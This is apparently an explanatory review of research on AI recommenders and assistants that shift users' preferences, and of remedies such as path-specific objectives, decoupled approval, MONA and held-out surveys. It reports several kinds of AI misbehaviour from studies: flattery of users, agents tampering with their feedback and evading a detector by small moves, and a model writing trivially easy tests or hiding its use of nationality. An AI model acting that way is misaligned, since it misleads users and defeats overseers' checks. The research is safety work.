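The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to receive posts from them. In a causal influence diagram, this is a path from the feed to the user's opinions through the list of followed accounts.

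The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, however, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off. The conclusion depends on comparing people who had originally chosen different feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these people may differ in ways that affect how they respond, such as their desire for control. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the result.

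It is also uncertain whether the political shift was a side effect. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from a score based on engagement with no term for users' opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and their experiment cannot show whether anybody intended the political shift.

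These results also affect how to read earlier null results. Gauthier and colleagues describe a large study during the 2020 US election in which moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed changed the content they saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This is good evidence that removing an algorithm does little in the short run, but weaker evidence that the algorithm never had an effect, because participants had already used it and could keep following the same accounts. A 2018 experiment did reduce polarization by having people deactivate Facebook, which also cut them off from those accounts.

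### Reordering posts to make users less hostile

Affective polarization did not change when people switched X's algorithm on or off, but researchers have changed it by targeting it directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for about a week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting reduction in polarization as 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

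Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment around the 2024 US election. For six months, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and reduced the gap in how warmly people rated the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. For comparison, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

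The reduction was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the study had ten primary outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one such result by luck alone. However, the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and similar experiments have found effects of about the same size. Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence. They surveyed people while the new rankings were still running, so they could not tell whether the effect would last after the rankings ended.

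Four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarization, so their effects on it were intended. The fifth added posts from reliable news sources to improve users' knowledge of the news. It had no significant effect on their knowledge but reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction of the five. That reduction is closer to a side effect, although an earlier experiment had given the researchers reason to expect it.

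The alternative rankings also affected the measures that companies usually track. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences overall. A recommender scored on time spent would therefore have scored higher with the new rankings on X and lower with them on Facebook. Neither score would have measured the change in users' feelings about their opponents.

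### Flattery and deference in conversations with chatbots

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic answers more, were more likely to return to them, and often described sycophantic models as objective or fair. These findings concern trust and repeat use, not changes in values, but they suggest that a company optimising for return visits would reward flattery.

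*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes two more direct tests. In one, 200 people discussed a topic with assistants that had different personas, and the researchers examined changes in the participants' opinions and confidence. In the other, 198 people revised emails with an assistant's feedback. Samples of this size are best suited to finding large effects. A simple comparison between two groups of 100 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, about four times the size of the political effects on X.

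Much larger datasets of ordinary conversations exist, but they lack random assignment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: giving them false beliefs, leading them to value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or leading them to act against their values. Claude models rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

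Most of these ratings concern a conversation's potential to disempower the user. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs of an actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |

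Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

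Sharma and colleagues detected no effects on users' value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They could detect an effect only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation, and a user who had fully adopted a new standard would have no reason to express regret. Many users asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or should leave a partner, and rarely disputed the answers.

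Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made value judgments that were not their own, partly because those signs often included regret. Users' ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

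This comparison is limited because users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People may have liked these conversations for reasons unrelated to disempowerment potential.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and used a standard preference model to select the best answers. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering.

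In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new Claude models. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track changes in individual users.

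### Slow changes and questions nobody asked

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, but a user may rely on a feed or an assistant for many years. If an algorithm narrowed its readers' interests by 0.02 standard deviations a month for five years, the total would be 1.2 standard deviations, a very large change. In a six-week experiment, the change would be only 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

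Real changes may stop accumulating. Stray and colleagues suspect that their experiment captured the full effect on individual users, because industry experience suggests that people adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, calls the effects on X small but notes that they appeared after just seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

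Researchers could follow users for longer without assigning them to groups, but then it is hard to identify causes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may be using it because they are isolated. Li and colleagues add that a dangerous answer leaves a record others can inspect, but a user may gradually become less willing to consider other views without leaving such a record.

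Random assignment also misses changes that both groups share. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. Friends and colleagues who use the model would then influence people in a control group. If the users' opinions moved by 0.3 standard deviations and the control group's by 0.2, the experiment would show a difference of only 0.1.

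Finally, a survey can detect only the changes its questions cover. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's algorithm on partisanship or affective polarization. They detected an effect on political attitudes only because they also asked about policy priorities and current events. None of the outcomes reported in these studies measures how broad a person's interests are. If a feed led a reader who once enjoyed science to care only about football, but left their political views unchanged, these outcomes would not show it.

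## Removing the agent's reason to change preferences

A penalty works only on the changes somebody has listed, and nobody can list in advance every change an agent might cause in its users. Some researchers have instead tried to design objectives under which an agent gains nothing by changing its users. Farquhar and colleagues developed a general version, the path-specific objective, and showed that several earlier proposals, including the frozen preference model, are special cases of it.

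### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. A delicate state is both subtle (it is hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberately influencing it can easily do harm). For the news app, Z could be the reader's interests, and S could include the articles on the page and the reader's clicks.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. People may disagree about which political views a reader should have, or may not trust a company's designers to decide. The law may forbid a reward, for instance if the delicate state is a share price and influencing it would be market manipulation. Sometimes the delicate state is the reward mechanism itself, so an agent could escape the penalty for altering it.

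Leaving the delicate state out of the reward is not enough to remove the agent's reason to change it, because an agent rewarded for real clicks can still get more of them by changing the reader's interests.

Removing that gain makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays closed if they fumble at random or even use it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

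### Scoring an action as if preferences took another course

To score an action a, the designer first chooses a default action ā and works out how the user's preferences would develop if the agent took it. The designer then calculates the reward that a would earn if preferences followed that course while everything else responded to a. In simplified notation, with U for total reward, the two objectives are:

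ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z_a)]

path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Z_a is the course of the user's preferences after the action being scored, and Z_ā is their course after the default action. Using Z_ā in place of Z_a to score the action removes every arrow in the causal influence diagram that runs into later preferences from the agent's action or the rest of the world. No path then runs from the action through preferences to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on preferences. It also gains nothing by keeping them as they are, unlike an agent that is penalized whenever the user's preferences change.

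Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the baseline.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Their simulated course under a default policy that the designer trusts | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| State | Their course under a rule for how they usually develop | The designer knows how they tend to develop |
| Fixed | Their value at the start | The designer can record them and expects little change |

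They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as useful approximations. A frozen preference model uses a fixed baseline. Whichever baseline the designer chooses must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designer used the preferences that the agent's own behaviour would produce, the objective would be the ordinary one again.

The choice of baseline can change what a user sees. Suppose a teenager clicks on 10 per cent of politics articles now, but would click on 30 per cent after a year of randomly chosen articles and 50 per cent after a year of politics. The teenager clicks on 20 per cent of sports articles throughout. For the last article of the year, a plan to show politics every day scores 0.5 under the ordinary objective, 0.3 with the random policy as the baseline, and 0.1 with a fixed baseline. Sport scores 0.2 under all three. If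 only that article counts, an agent with the fixed baseline chooses sport and serves the teenager's tastes of a year ago. An agent with the random-policy baseline chooses politics, and the teenager's click rate still rises to 50 per cent, although the agent gets no credit for the rise beyond 30 per cent.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts and the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but it is blocked by a person, whose position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path.

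| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward with the person's position fixed on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent barges along the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path because its objective is calculated as if the person stayed on the short one, which makes the short path worth nothing. In such a simple case, a penalty for barging would also work. To check the result, Farquhar and colleagues scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the path-specific agent had trained without. The ordinary agent's total was −1 and the path-specific agent's was 1.

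Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, so that it occasionally barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent deliberately took the short path, because the position was now fixed at "river" for its next decision. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes without setting out to cause them.

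A recommender that behaved this way would adapt to changes in a reader's interests that arose independently, but also to changes it had caused by accident. If the company reset the baseline every morning, each slight narrowing of the reader's interests would become the next day's starting point. Keeping the first day's baseline would avoid this, but the recommender would then serve outdated tastes.

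### Why experiments cannot supply the score

A company can estimate path-specific scores for effects within one time-step by showing different articles to randomly chosen readers. Estimating effects over longer periods this way requires extra assumptions.

Suppose the default is a science article and the company wants to score a football article. Half of readers would open the football article if they received it, and half would open the science article if they received that instead. Anyone who opens either article gets a follow-up link the next day and acquires a taste for long articles. The score should count the link but not the taste. Readers click the next day only if they have both.

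To score the football article, the company needs to give each reader the link if they would open it, and the taste if they would have opened the science article. The score is therefore the share of readers who would open both. If the same half of readers would open either article, the score is 0.5. If one half would open only football and the other half only science, the score is 0. An experiment gives the same results in both cases because each reader receives just one article. Whichever article readers receive, half open it and half click the next day.

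The difficulty is that opening the article affects the next day's clicks along two paths, only one of which counts, so the calculation requires this variable to have two different values for the same reader. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showing that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the diagram contains such a variable. No such variable exists within one time-step, because the action affects preferences and the rest of the world separately.

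In a simulation, a designer can run the same artificial reader twice with the same random numbers and calculate the score exactly. With real readers, the designer has to assume how the two cases are related. For example, if opening one article were independent of opening the other, the score would be 0.25. Weaker assumptions can sometimes give a range of scores. A wrong assumption makes the score inaccurate, but it does not restore the agent's incentive to change preferences as long as the baseline stays independent of the agent's action.

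### A recommender that still changes its users

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They trained 20 recommenders for 2,000 steps, using population-based training to copy the best ones every 10 steps. They treated users' interests as delicate but users' loyalty, or likelihood of returning, as robust, because they thought it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

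The researchers changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The new score counted the clicks users would have made if their interests had been set to a baseline, rather than their real clicks. The researchers tried three baselines: users' original interests, the interests users would have had after random recommendations, and interests set by a rule that slightly increased each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step.

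Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first, but led to more drift by the end.

None of the baselines stopped the drift. Even a program that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew to like what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, since it kept showing the same topics to the same users. The simulation was unstable by design, so removing the incentive could reduce the harm but not eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how close the result came to ideal behaviour, because they did not know which preferences the users ought to have.

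### Whether preferences are stable

One example of harm from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues call stability an empirical matter and a question of degree. They expect it to be more plausible for things that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences, and for things that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward.

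They also give an example of how a path-specific objective could fail. The articles that most interest a person with certain views might also radicalise them. An agent with this objective would show those articles because of the person's present views, and the person would become more extreme, even though the agent gained nothing from the change. This is a form of the mutual-information problem that Armstrong and Gorman raised against frozen preferences.

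The political shift in the seven-week experiment on X would count against the stability of preferences if it was a side effect of ranking posts by engagement, but the experiment could not establish that it was. If preferences are unstable, a company that adopts a path-specific objective still needs to measure what happens to its users.

The objective can still work when the model omits some of the ways an agent influences a user. Suppose articles change a reader's interests through the reader's friends, and the model has no node for friends. The calculation replaces the reader's interests with the baseline regardless of how they changed, so leaving out friends does not create an incentive to change those interests.

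An incomplete description of the preferences themselves is more serious. If the model lists the topics a reader likes but omits a taste for outrage, the baseline does not hold that taste fixed. The agent can then gain by cultivating it if predicted clicks still rise with it, for instance through the reader's recent history. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state, and make a moral decision about what belongs in that state.

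### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an earlier version of the idea, which she credits to Chris Olah. Let B be the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, such as a user's preferences, and let C be the outcome. The agent chooses a distribution d over actions. To evaluate an alternative d′, the designer draws one action from d to determine B and a separate action from d′ to determine everything else about C. The distribution d is optimal if no alternative does better:

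v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with B drawn after an action from d, and C drawn after an action from d′ with B held fixed

The baseline here is the agent's own behaviour, which can have odd results. In Taylor's example, an AI has two main actions and two less valuable ones. It can make ten paperclips, after which a person presses a shutdown button, or shut down immediately, in which case nobody presses it. Paperclips count only if nobody presses the button, and shutting down immediately counts for 10 only if somebody does.

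If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, making paperclips appears to be worth 10(1 − p) and shutting down appears to be worth 10p. The only stable solution is to do each half the time, which appears to be worth 5. The real value is always 0, because each action leads to the button state in which it is worthless. A trusted default policy avoids this circularity.

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the agent also ignores evidence about B. If a coin toss decides whether somebody presses the button, the agent may see the result and still act as if it were unknown. A similar recommender might ignore signs that a user was about to become a parent. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline starts from the current state, so it can take such signs into account.

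Taylor expected B to be hard to define precisely in any practical application. Her method ignores every route through B, including routes nobody has listed, but it does not protect any part of the user's preferences that the definition of B leaves out.

### Approval for actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant trained by regularly asking its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by making them more inclined to give high ratings. Under the paper's remedy, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and only the action it asked about gets the credit or blame.

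Suppose a user would rate an honest answer 6 and a flattering answer 4, but receiving flattery puts the user in a good mood that adds 5 points to any rating. Under ordinary training, the honest answer gets 6 and the flattering answer gets 9, so the assistant learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, if the assistant gives each answer half the time, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to both ratings. The honest answer then gets 8.5 and the flattering answer 6.5, so the assistant learns to be honest.

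Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if an action shifts the ratings of all possible questions by the same amount. They acknowledge this assumption is too strong for many real settings. A change in values probably violates it, because people whose values change will raise some ratings and not others. If flattery instead made the user fonder of flattery, it might add 5 points only to ratings of flattering answers. When the assistant actually flatters with probability q, the average rating for flattery is then 4 + 5q, which exceeds 6 once q is above 0.4. An assistant that starts by flattering half the time would learn to flatter more, whereas one that starts at 20 per cent would learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method may still work if actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough.

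In their experiments, an agent collected apples in a three-dimensional world and could corrupt its feedback by moving the blocks that stored it.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

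The middle two rows use the same learning algorithm, policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Uesato and colleagues also tried ordinary training with a detector that penalised tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupled approval does not require a list of the channels through which an agent could influence a user. In the experiments, the method worked even though the source of approval did not try to recognise tampering. It can therefore handle a channel that the agent's objective does not record, if that channel changes all of a user's ratings equally. However, the tampering in these experiments involved moving blocks in a game, which is very different from changing what a person values.

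### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

An assistant that learns what its user wants while it is acting can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an assistant to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, but only the career the parent names counts. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal with the higher reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable, because the agent's actions can change the goal it expects to learn.

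An unriggable process keeps the expected goal the same whatever the agent does, but the agent can still manipulate the process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour still has a 50 per cent chance of being the rewarded colour, so the process is unriggable, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

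The stricter requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, so that the agent's goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by referring to a default policy. For instance, an agent could maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. Writing its own message would not change what they would have written.

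They tested this in a small grid where an agent could ask either parent or go straight to the banker's money or the doctor's stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking them because not asking left each career with a 50 per cent weight. It took the money for an expected reward of 4.9 under its own objective, but its reward by the correct standard was −0.1. The agent with the counterfactual goal fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

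For a personal assistant, the equivalent goal would be to satisfy the preferences the user would have had without it. The assistant could not influence this goal through any channel, whether or not its objective represents that channel, because nothing it does can change what would have happened in its absence. But someone still has to estimate those preferences, and data from people who already use the assistant may reflect its influence. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which makes it harder to let users correct the assistant later.

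### Approval one step at a time

An agent cannot profit from a slow change in its user if training never rewards an action for what happens later. This is the principle behind Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MONA*. The agent maximises the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

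The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can therefore learn actions with long-term benefits, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits. In the causal influence diagram, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but not on those of later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which predicts clicks from users' original opinions, as a special case with no immediate reward.

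One experiment with MONA used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for valid tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests it had not written.

In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model described applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which let it use their nationality when deciding on the loan without mentioning it. Models trained with MONA did not learn to do this, although both methods used the same feedback.

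Neither task involved changing a user's preferences, but the principle also applies to the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Exposing him to them loses the agent 100 points at first and increases its reward only after he has changed, so an agent trained on one step at a time would not do it for the later reward. This protection fails if Bob himself gives the approval after the first exposure has changed him. The overseer should therefore judge an answer before it affects the user, or be someone the answer does not affect.

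MONA also does not prevent harmful behavior that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since one flattering answer can earn a good rating by itself. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

How the overseer determines approval also matters. When the researchers based it on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned. A recommender company could make a similar mistake by basing approval on the number of clicks from readers over the following month. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how to construct approval, using learned approval in another of the original test environments, where an agent can block a camera with one box and then collect a reward twice.

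In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and people could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first. MONA may also prevent an agent from finding good strategies that people do not understand. Some of their concerns have since become more pressing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work.

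MONA does not need a model of the user's preferences, so it removes the agent's reward for setting up a later benefit, even through effects that nobody has modeled. But it does not stop the agent from changing a user by accident. For example, an overseer might approve a front page full of football every morning because the reader enjoys it, without foreseeing that the reader will lose interest in science over the following months.

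## Measuring the changes an agent causes in its users

Most of the remedies described so far need an estimate of the user's preferences. A frozen preference model needs an estimate of the reader's interests in January, and a path-specific objective needs an estimate of how those interests would have developed under a default policy. A company that wants to penalise a change has to detect it first. Myopic approval and decoupled approval don't need these estimates, but an agent trained with either can still change its users by accident, and the company would have to measure the users to find out.

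One proposal is for a company to collect data on how its system affects people, or at least on their resulting preferences.

### Splitting an arrow into measured variables

The news app's diagram has a single arrow from articles to later interests. The company could replace part of that arrow with nodes for what a reader knows about the football league and how often the reader's friends mention football, then collect data on both. Holtman similarly added a node for gameplay knowledge when redrawing the mobile game's diagram.

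Suppose that a front page full of football lowers interest in science by 6 points out of 100 over a year. The page also raises knowledge of the league by 10 points, and each of those points lowers interest in science by 0.2 points, so this route accounts for 2 of the 6 points. The page also leads to five more conversations about football a month, and each of these lowers interest in science by another 0.2 points, which accounts for 1 more point. The direct arrow now represents the remaining 3 points, which cover every route that nobody has named.

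This breakdown is less reliable than the total because the company can randomly assign front pages but not conversations. A reader who starts a job among football fans will talk about football more and may also lose interest in science, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that loss to the conversations. To estimate the total of 6 points, the company needs only a random comparison of front pages and a measure of interest in science. The total also includes effects through routes the company hasn't identified. A company with a limited budget should therefore measure interests before routes. Overlooking a route would leave the change only partly explained, but the company wouldn't detect the change at all without asking about science.

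### Surveys with a held-out group

To measure the feed's total effect, the company could give a randomly chosen held-out group of readers a reference feed, such as articles in order of publication, and ask all readers the same questions several times a year. Suppose average interest in science falls from 60 to 50 among readers of the ordinary feed and from 60 to 56 in the held-out group. The ordinary feed has then lowered interest by 6 points compared with the reference feed. Without the held-out group, the company would have estimated the effect at 10 points.

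Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare three ways to study how chatbots affect people over time:

| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Can isolate the cause of a change | People drop out, and may act differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations |
| Field studies | Observe ordinary use on a large scale | Cannot establish causes; companies hold most of the data |
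| Simulated users | Expose nobody to harm | Become unrealistic over long periods; cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

The trials lasted between three and twelve weeks. Longer trials would give people more time to drop out, which can hide the agent's effect. If the readers who lose interest in science also stop answering, the answers from the remaining readers will show very little change.

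The timing of questions matters too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing feelings with a chatbot made people more likely to choose a chatbot over a person next time. But the researchers asked immediately after the conversation, so they could not rule out that the effect was brief. They then ran a month-long study with OpenAI, in which they randomly assigned participants to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with a chatbot every day.

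The questions also need to stay the same from one survey to the next. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the researchers asked participants about AI chatbots in general at the start, but about their own chatbot in the weekly surveys. They left the starting answers out of one analysis because the two questions measured different things.

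Instead of asking people questions, a company could use a model to score what they write. Mitchell and colleagues consider such scores weak approximations that need careful validation, and warn that a person may have a state of mind without ever expressing it. Timing also matters. Even if the amount of text is the same, someone who mentions depressive thoughts once a week for ten weeks may be at higher risk than someone who mentions them ten times in one conversation, who may just be exploring the topic.

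### Predicting changes before release

Surveys measure a feed's effects only after people have used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people. They represent a user's preferences and each item as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the dot product of the two vectors is the value the user gets from the item. At each step, the recommender offers several items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may then change.

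A company's logs contain the selections and picks but not the preferences. Carroll and colleagues connect them with a choice model, which they assume the company knows:

P(user picks item x) ∝ share of x in the selection × exp(β × value of x)

The larger β is, the more consistently the user picks the items they value most. The method then has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on past logs. Given a user's history, it estimates the user's next preferences, and the choice model turns these into a predicted pick. Training improves the match between predicted and real picks.
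2. Give the new recommender a user's history and let it make a selection.
3. Simulate the user's pick, add it to the history, and repeat.
4. Average many such simulations to estimate how preferences would develop.

The old recommender may already have changed the company's users. Carroll and colleagues therefore also train a network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. Another network estimates how those preferences would have developed if the user had received different recommendations from the start.

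The prediction depends heavily on the choice model. Suppose a reader picks football 77 per cent of the time when the app offers football and science equally. With β = 2, the reader values football 0.6 more than science, but with β = 4, only 0.3 more. A company may not be able to tell from the logs alone which β is right. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model predicted picks less well in their tests, so a company could use prediction errors to improve its model. Several sets of preferences can still explain the same picks, however.

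### The penalty for unsafe shifts

Carroll and colleagues choose some ways a user's preferences could develop that they consider reasonably safe. They treat large departures from these as potentially unwanted, without trying to define which preference changes are bad. In one of the safe cases, the user keeps their initial preferences. In another, which they call natural preference shifts, preferences develop as they would with random recommendations, which are meant to approximate having no recommender.

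They measure the distance from a safe course by asking how much less the user would have valued the same picks with the safe preferences:

D = Σ E[value by actual preferences − value by safe preferences]

For example, if a reader now values a football article at 0.8 but would have valued it at 0.5 after random recommendations, picking one adds 0.3 to the distance. A recommender can then lose points for distance from both safe courses. If each distance has a weight of one third, the penalised score at each step is

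V − ⅓(V − V₀) − ⅓(V − V_random) = ⅓(V + V₀ + V_random)

Here V is the value of the recommendation under the user's actual preferences, V₀ is its value under their initial preferences, and V_random is its value under the preferences they would have after random recommendations. The experiments used this equal weighting. Carroll and colleagues warn that a company should not optimise for initial preferences alone, because the recommender would then act to keep its users' preferences from changing.

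Carroll and colleagues tested the method entirely on simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. The users' preferences started near 130 degrees and gradually shifted toward those they expected their feed to satisfy. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were around 80 degrees and especially around 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences to one of those points. The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The networks predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules, even when the choice model was somewhat wrong.

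The table below shows results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A myopic recommender maximises its score one step at a time, and a long-term recommender maximises its total score over all steps.

| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | By initial preferences | After random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
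| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe courses. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender and 8 per cent lower than with the ordinary myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

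Training maximised the total, so the penalised recommenders' high totals are unsurprising. These results are evidence that a recommender can learn to avoid the listed changes, but not that the total measures what is good for a user.

A real company could not observe anyone's true preferences, so it would have to use the learned networks for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues tested this, the networks' estimates put the recommenders in the correct order but were too high for the harmful ones. For an ordinary long-term recommender trained on simulated picks, the estimated total was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true total of 15.52. A company could therefore use such estimates to choose between two recommenders, but it would be risky to use them to decide whether one is safe enough to release.

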